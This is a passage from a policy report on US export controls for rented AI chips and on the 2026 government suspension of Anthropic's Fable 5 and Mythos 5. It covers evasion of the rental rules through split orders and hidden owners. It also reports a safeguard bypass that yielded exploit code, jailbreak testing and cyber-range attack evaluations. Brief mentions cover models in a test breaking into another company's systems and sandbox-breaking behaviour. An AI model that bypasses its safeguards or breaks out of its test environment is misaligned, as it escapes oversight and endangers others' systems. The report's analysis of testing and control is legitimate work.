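| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
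|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. If Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips were all B200s, they came to 45 times the new limit.

A tenant can still train a useful model below the limit. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, and dividing the 12 million limit by 16 gives 750,000 trillion calculations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the tenant gets about 2.6 × 10²² calculations a day. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the EU uses 10²³ calculations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ has high-impact capabilities.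 The tenant would pass 10²³ in about four days and 10²⁵ in just under 13 months. With 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency, reaching 10²⁵ would take a little over six months.

Few companies would wait a year to train a model that competitors could finish in weeks. The limit therefore makes it very hard to train a leading model at a single site, but customers can still train smaller models, run experiments, and adjust models that someone else has trained. The limit will also allow more as algorithms improve. If these improvements keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a model that takes 13 months to train today would take about seven weeks after two years.

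The rule limits how many chips a tenant can use at once, not its total computing. A restricted company that runs 757 H100s for a year gets as much computing as one that runs 9,084 for a month. A limit on GPU-hours would treat the two alike, but it would be harder to check at the time a supplier ships the chips.

### Splitting orders and hiding owners

BIS adds together the chips at linked data centres to stop tenants from splitting a large order across sites. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. The law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit applies to all restricted customers combined or to each company separately. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the data centre exceeds the limit under the first reading but not under the second.

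Neither reading stops a company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would have 7,000 chips, and no operator would know about the other nine orders. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult because the chips need to exchange huge amounts of data. But the company could run separate experiments at each site, or use all ten to serve its customers. Only a shared register of tenants, or a government that compares operators' records, would reveal the total.

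A customer that hid its owner would defeat the rule more completely. A supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" under these regulations includes awareness of a high probability of such use, but a supplier that receives a false answer with plausible documents, and sees no other warning signs, may have nothing to act on.

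The Chinese developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead because that might attract less scrutiny, according to Mint. The new rule covers both subsidiaries if their ownership is visible, but it would miss a company whose local shareholders secretly held their shares for the developer. A data centre that helps set up such an arrangement has no reason to report it.

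### Deadlines, exclusions and the five countries

Data centres must keep complying after they buy their chips. An operator that later starts serving restricted companies above the limit needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Operators that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. BIS will decide applications case by case. It has not defined "significant", although the term seems to mean the 12 million limit.

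BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced chips for a restricted company, and it now interprets this requirement as covering chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power. It wants violators to report themselves. The new interpretation is hard on operators who relied on BIS's earlier position. In August 2026, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* still described remote access as legal, while reporting that BIS's enforcement staff were listing the countries where it happened.

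One exclusion covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online shop can rent any number of chips to decide which shoes to show each visitor, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must not generate new content, so the shop can't use the same chips for a chatbot that recommends shoes. The operator will need to monitor what runs on the chips, since the shop could quickly switch them to training a language model.

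The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to reach prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor can therefore receive chips without the licence a Malaysian company there would need, but it must still obey the limit on serving restricted customers.

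### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is the obvious case to test the rule against. Officials have confirmed they are investigating it but have not announced a finding that it broke the law.

According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and the departments promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating.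 On November 23 the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN's AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026), but that is an administrative decision and not a conviction.

The allegations come mostly from The New York Times. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which relays the newspaper's report. American officials who visited a Malaysian subsidiary found some of the chips still in boxes and suspected that they might go to China, but had no firm proof. A later summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* claimed that Megaspeed had helped to move around $2 billion worth of chips into China. In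 UDN's account, however, that figure is the value of the chips Megaspeed bought, not of any it may have smuggled.

The newspaper also reported that the Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

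Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, but renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia was widely considered legal. The new rule would have affected both parts of Megaspeed's alleged business by requiring its suppliers to ask who its tenants were and BIS to approve the shipments in advance. The ownership check looks less useful, because Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed and concluded that it had its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese shareholders. The same documents might have satisfied a supplier under the new rule. Licensing each shipment seems more likely to have helped, but only if licensing officials know what the investigators know.

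### How much would the rule slow China?

Chinese companies provide some of the best evidence that the rule will hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's chief executive had earlier called bans on advanced chips a bigger problem than money. Chinese chips can't fill the gap quickly. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

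China's computing power would still grow under the rule, but more slowly. The Institute for Progress expected it to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule ended all those rentals and nothing replaced them, China would have about 6 million, still 30 percent more than in 2026. If customers kept half the rentals by hiding their ownership or splitting their orders, it would have 7.4 million.

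The effect on Chinese models could be modest. According to the same study, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the whole delay came from computing power, each halving of China's supply would add about 1.6 months, and losing 24 percent would add about three weeks. This estimate is crude because the 24 percent is a share of all computing power, while the 16-fold gap is in training alone, and because Chinese developers also catch up by copying American models' answers. A company that trained mainly on rented chips would be set back far more. By the same arithmetic, losing three quarters of its training capacity would delay it by more than three months.

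Smuggling would reduce the effect further. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025 before American authorities broke it up. A company that can no longer rent in Malaysia has more reason to pay smugglers. Smuggled chips are worse for the United States than rented ones because an operator can keep records of a tenant's use and cut off its access, while nobody can switch off a chip once it is in China.

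Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. Restrictions are already affecting Southeast Asia. The Jakarta Post reports that Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region while they dealt with the tighter controls. Malaysia probably has the most to lose, because it has gained the most from data centre construction.

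The sale of H200 chips to China weakens the argument that restricting rentals will push it to build its own chips. The United States began to allow some of these sales in January 2026, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that the sales did not seem to change China's plans to replace American chips. If selling chips doesn't slow the Chinese industry, refusing to rent them may not speed it up much. Losing customers in China would also matter more to Nvidia's Chinese rivals than losing data center tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and China is already encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips.

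The January policy is also hard to reconcile with the November rule. A Chinese company could apply to own H200s in Shanghai, where American officials would struggle to see how it used them, while a foreign data centre that wanted to rent it 758 of the same chips would also need a licence. A government that mainly wanted to know what Chinese developers were doing would prefer monitored rentals to sales. The contradiction matters less in practice for now because Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

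### Data to collect in the next year

BIS could use the first licence applications to measure how much Chinese companies were renting before the rule, by requiring each applicant to provide its rental records for 2025 and 2026. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell how far rentals fell. The monthly reports on American companies in the five countries won't provide it, because they record who receives the chips but not who rents them.

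| Data | If the rule works | If companies evade it or move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Licence decisions | BIS refuses or limits risky rentals, and those tenants' use falls | Refused tenants reappear under new names |
| GPU-hours rented by restricted companies | Total hours fall across all countries | Hours fall in Malaysia but rise where checks are weaker |
| Size of each rental | No unusual cluster below the limit | Many new tenants rent 700 to 757 H100s |
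| Chips imported and electricity used | The two rise together | Imports rise much faster, as if chips were in boxes or had left |
| Sales of Chinese AI chips | Output stays close to existing plans | Buyers replace lost rentals with Huawei chips |

Malaysia may supply some of the electricity figures, because its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The size of rentals would be especially informative, because an honest company has no particular reason to stop at 757 chips. Since some will still do so to avoid the paperwork, investigators would also need to check whether the new tenants share owners, staff or code.

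The release dates of Chinese models are a poor measure of the limit's effect, though they will attract more attention than any of these figures. Developers delay models for many reasons, and a three-week effect would be impossible to detect in a handful of releases. The evidence would be much better if companies that lost most of their rented chips had delays of several months and DeepSeek, which has trained on its own stock of chips in China, had no similar delay.

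## Enforcing a nationality rule at short notice: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two AI models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, including Americans. Five months later, BIS, an agency within the department, restricted access to rented chips based on the customer's home country.

### From release to restoration

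In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic thought it too risky to distribute widely, to a limited group of companies and institutions. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use Mythos through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

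On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Automated filters called classifiers checked its conversations, and requests about hacking went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners to help them defend computer systems.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the Trump administration about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as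 little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on a list attached to his letter, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The licence requirement for foreign users of Mythos 5 now depended on their employer as well as their citizenship, so Anthropic could serve a Chinese engineer at a listed company without a licence but still needed one if the engineer worked elsewhere. The letter did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations,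 so Americans elsewhere still had no access.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had returned only to some US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including those abroad.

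### The legal grounds, and what counted as the export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which allows BIS to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two grounds:

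1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. BIS's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is a strange basis for a worldwide ban, which covers people with no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country. The first ground has no such limit, but it still requires an export.

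In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might have been controlling, each of which would have affected different people.

| What is controlled | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Customers never receive the weights, so this would not justify cutting them off |
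| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive them | Commerce named the models, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone make or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and employee | BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

The order was new because Commerce chose the broadest of these. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered the weights of some advanced models, but Commerce had never treated the use of a model as an export. BIS's published opinions on remote computing suggested that such use was not an export, and so did the pending Remote Access Security Act.

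The part of the order about foreigners in the United States depended on the deemed export rule, under which an export occurs only if a company "releases" technology or source code to someone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code, so Anthropic has released nothing. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

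Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison may understate the government's case, because the Chinese companies that had 16 million exchanges with Claude evidently found distillation worth the effort. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, and the order stopped foreign users from asking any.

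A broader argument also supports the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant to govern things like a model useful to both soldiers and civilians. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to model access, but a weaker reason to think that existing law already covered it.

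### Why a limit on foreigners stopped Americans too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could presumably have blocked connections from abroad, but this would not have satisfied the order, because foreign nationals in the United States would still have had access.

Billing addresses and passports would not have been enough to establish who the order covered either. Harvard Law Review reports that Commerce used the regulations' definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed to know whether a user with an Indian passport also had a green card.

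The legal risk made a partial shutdown unattractive, and a cautious lawyer with 90 minutes to decide would turn the model off for everyone. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and 60 million of them are foreign persons. A nationality check that wrongly admits one foreign person in 1,000 lets in 60,000, and each could count as an unlicensed export. If the check also wrongly refuses one American in 1,000, the company turns away 40,000 customers but breaks no export rule.

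Anthropic could have applied for licences instead, but Steptoe noted that it would have needed them for all the affected foreign nationals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some of the Anthropic staff who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals, so the order also kept them from working on a flaw that the government wanted fixed.

Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It put more pressure on the government than a notice to foreign users would have. Anthropic did not restore Fable 5 for verified Americans during the next two weeks. Two weeks may have been too short to build a system for checking them, or Anthropic, which called the order a misunderstanding, may have expected to get the order lifted before it could finish one.

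A jurisdiction rule would have been easier to obey. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because of the effect on American business. If Commerce had done the same in June, Anthropic could have blocked foreign connections and customers and kept serving people in the United States. Some users abroad would have used virtual private networks to get around the block, but a foreign agent could also have used an American's documents to pass a hurried nationality check.

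### What selective enforcement would have needed

Checking individual customers at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign nationals can also reach a controlled model through a company's internal tools, automated agents, or any software that passes on their requests.

| Source of the request | Why the user's status is unknown | What the provider would need |
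|---|---|---|
| Personal account | No verified citizenship or residency on file | Proof of status at sign-up, and a check that the same person is logging in |
| Company account | One contract covers staff of many nationalities | A separate login for each employee, and the employer's certificate of who may use the model |
| Product built on the model | The provider sees the product's access key, not the product's users | A contract that makes the seller check its own users and keep records |
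| Automated agent | Several people may set its tasks or read its results | A named person responsible for it, and limits on who receives its output |
| The developer's own systems | Foreign engineers run and repair the model | Separate permissions for using the model, testing it and reaching its weights |

The provider would also need logs of who made each request and which model handled it. The model isn't always obvious, because many companies set their tools to use a developer's latest model automatically or to switch to another when the first is busy. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for aliases and fallback settings that could send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone choosing it.

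A nationality rule needs to specify whether it controls use of a model or the model's answers before anyone can write software to enforce it. Login checks cannot resolve this ambiguity for company accounts. Suppose an analyst in a bank's London office asks an American colleague in New York to put a question to Fable 5 and email her the reply. The analyst has not used the model, but if the rule controls answers, her colleague has exported one by sending the email.

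A shared supercomputer that prepares has a much better chance of complying than a public chatbot. At the example facility with 5,000 users, ten staff taking five minutes per document could check 180 users in 90 minutes. Checking all 5,000 would take each of them about 42 hours, even if every user sent the right document immediately. If the facility had recorded each user's status when it opened the account, it could find and suspend the affected accounts within the hour. Those records would not cover visitors to its science gateways.

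A facility that records everyone's status has to protect sensitive documents and update them when people move or naturalise, even if no order ever arrives. The records also let a government impose a nationality rule on the facility with little extra work. A facility that wants to be ready for an emergency might reasonably collect them only for the few accounts that can reach unreleased models or weights.

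### Did the rule fit the threat?

The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An anonymous official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

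Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had revealed nothing special. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence officer who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

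Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told The Wall Street Journal that such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's own model tester, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

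The government still had some reason for concern on June 12. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A method that unlocked a harmless ability might have been a first step towards unlocking a dangerous one. Officials could not rule this out in an afternoon, so a short pause for testing would have been defensible.

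However, this was a reason to pause the model for everyone, because an American criminal could have used the same method, and so could a foreign state with an American's account. Anthropic's experience with 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a state could easily have got one. With the invented figures used earlier for a public chatbot, a nationality rule would prevent less than 3 percent of expected loss. The order stopped all misuse of Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

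The order probably restricted access by nationality because export law regulates what foreigners receive, and Commerce had no comparable power to take a model away from Americans. Another possible reason is that Anthropic set off the dispute by giving a South Korean telecoms firm access to strong versions of the model before the White House had agreed, a claim the Council on Foreign Relations mentions. If so, a limit on foreign access would make more sense, though limiting only that firm would have made more sense than limiting all foreigners.

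The eventual solution applied to users of every nationality. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Since Fable 5 was already sending suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, Commerce could perhaps have asked Anthropic to send all requests about software security there for two weeks and keep Fable 5 available for everything else.

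### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models. The interruption was more serious for businesses that had already built on Fable 5.

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports the company's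 claim that every day without the model disrupted its product and operations.

Fable 5 had been available for just over three days before the shutdown, so Legion is unlikely to have depended on it completely. But the suit shows how a nationality rule can harm an American company through its foreign staff and suppliers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

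Allies lost access as well. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that countries without a leading AI developer should assume the US government can withdraw access to American models within days, and should negotiate guarantees and keep alternatives ready. As written, the order also barred UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. UK AISI's access to new models was later interrupted.

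The roughly 200 firms with the earlier Mythos model, including many of the companies that defend widely used software, seem to have kept it. Commerce's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. Foreign engineers at those firms could apparently keep using a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public, while ordinary users in the United States could not use one with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied.

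Some of the harm continued after July 1. Fable 5 came back slightly less useful because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm, which would be hard to measure because it includes both short interruptions and lasting mistrust.

### A licensing system in practice?

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, described the action against Fable 5 as the preclearance system the executive order had ruled out.

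The events that followed are the strongest evidence for this view. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

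Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not published its framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

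A developer under a formal licensing system at least knows what to submit, to whom and by when. Anthropic had worked with the government on safety testing before launch and still lost its model three days after launch. That may discourage other companies from telling the government about flaws. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for reviewing a model not depend on what its developer chooses to disclose.

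Many critics of the order still want the government to have emergency powers. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block models that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The case for such a power became stronger in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models in a test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, require developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop.

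Writing a new regulation takes months, and a model that is helping attackers can do great damage in days, so officials need an emergency power they can use before they have all the facts. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened them. The written finding would probably have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 could not, and why the danger depended on the user's citizenship.

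## What the limits do to safety testing across borders

As written, the June 2026 order to Anthropic barred all foreign users, including UK AISI, Britain's government model tester, from the company's newest models. In September AISI lost access again, to Anthropic's next model, and the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. How much harm this did depends on what AISI would have found and whether American testers would have found it anyway.

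### What foreign testers contribute

AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with a foothold in the network and has to break into the rest without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

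Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of the nine by chance nearly one time in five. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model could finish the attack than that the later version was better. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the ranges lacked the staff and software that defend a real network, and that the tests did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so a model that finishes The Last Ones might still fail against a well-defended bank.

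The tests showed AISI that models' cyber abilities were improving faster than it had forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend.

AISI was surprised again in December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any risk analysis from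 2025 or earlier as outdated. An American test could have led to the same advice only if the US government had shared the result.

AISI also looks for ways around models' safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. But the announcement doesn't identify any flaw that a developer fixed because of AISI, and developers were strengthening their safeguards anyway, so the 40-fold figure doesn't measure AISI's contribution. The June repair of Fable 5's safeguards,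 which CAISI examined, is better documented, but it began with a report from Amazon, not from a government tester.

Developers use AISI's results when they assess a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes AISI's cyber range tests alongside five of Anthropic's own evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of its monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can spot misbehaviour.

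The value of a second tester depends on how much its methods differ from the first tester's. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and CAISI finds 60. If AISI works independently and can find half of all the flaws, it would find about 20 of the 40 that CAISI missed. If it mostly repeats CAISI's tests, it might find only 5 of them.

Joint exercises, by contrast, encourage testers to use the same methods. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, before its release. The international network of AI institutes has run a pilot exercise using Britain's Inspect software and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Common software makes results easier to compare, but it may also cause every tester to miss the same problems.

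Bucknall and colleagues think international work could be especially useful for testing models in many languages, because such testing takes people who know each language and culture. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, according to its *System Card* (2026). A safeguard that failed only in Japanese or Swahili could have passed that test, and testers in Tokyo or Nairobi would have been more likely to notice the failure.

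### How AISI lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, along with Fable 5.1, a public version of the same model with stronger safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1 to test before its release but AISI had not. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

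On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On October 12 Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

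| Model | Date (2026) | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly not; never officially confirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 (system card) | AISI tested it, but possibly only after release |

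AISI was excluded from Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic has never publicly explained why. It announced that the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This suggests that the government was involved, but doesn't show whether it gave an instruction or Anthropic acted on its own.

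Reports of the White House request rely mostly on anonymous sources, but a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and a senior American official defended the policy to Politico. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. It is less certain that AISI went without the three models released on September 22. Kelly reported that AISI would not get them, but according to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

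The American official also told Politico that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. American agencies may have already finished with the model, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official implied.

A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit described the October announcement as a reversal of US policy. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to The Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He said that AISI would be able to test models before release, but this leaves open whether American agencies would still test them first. He also admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any arrangement being permanent.

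Anthropic's next major release suggests that the arrangement worked. AISI, Frontier Design and the American evaluation group METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release on November 9, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

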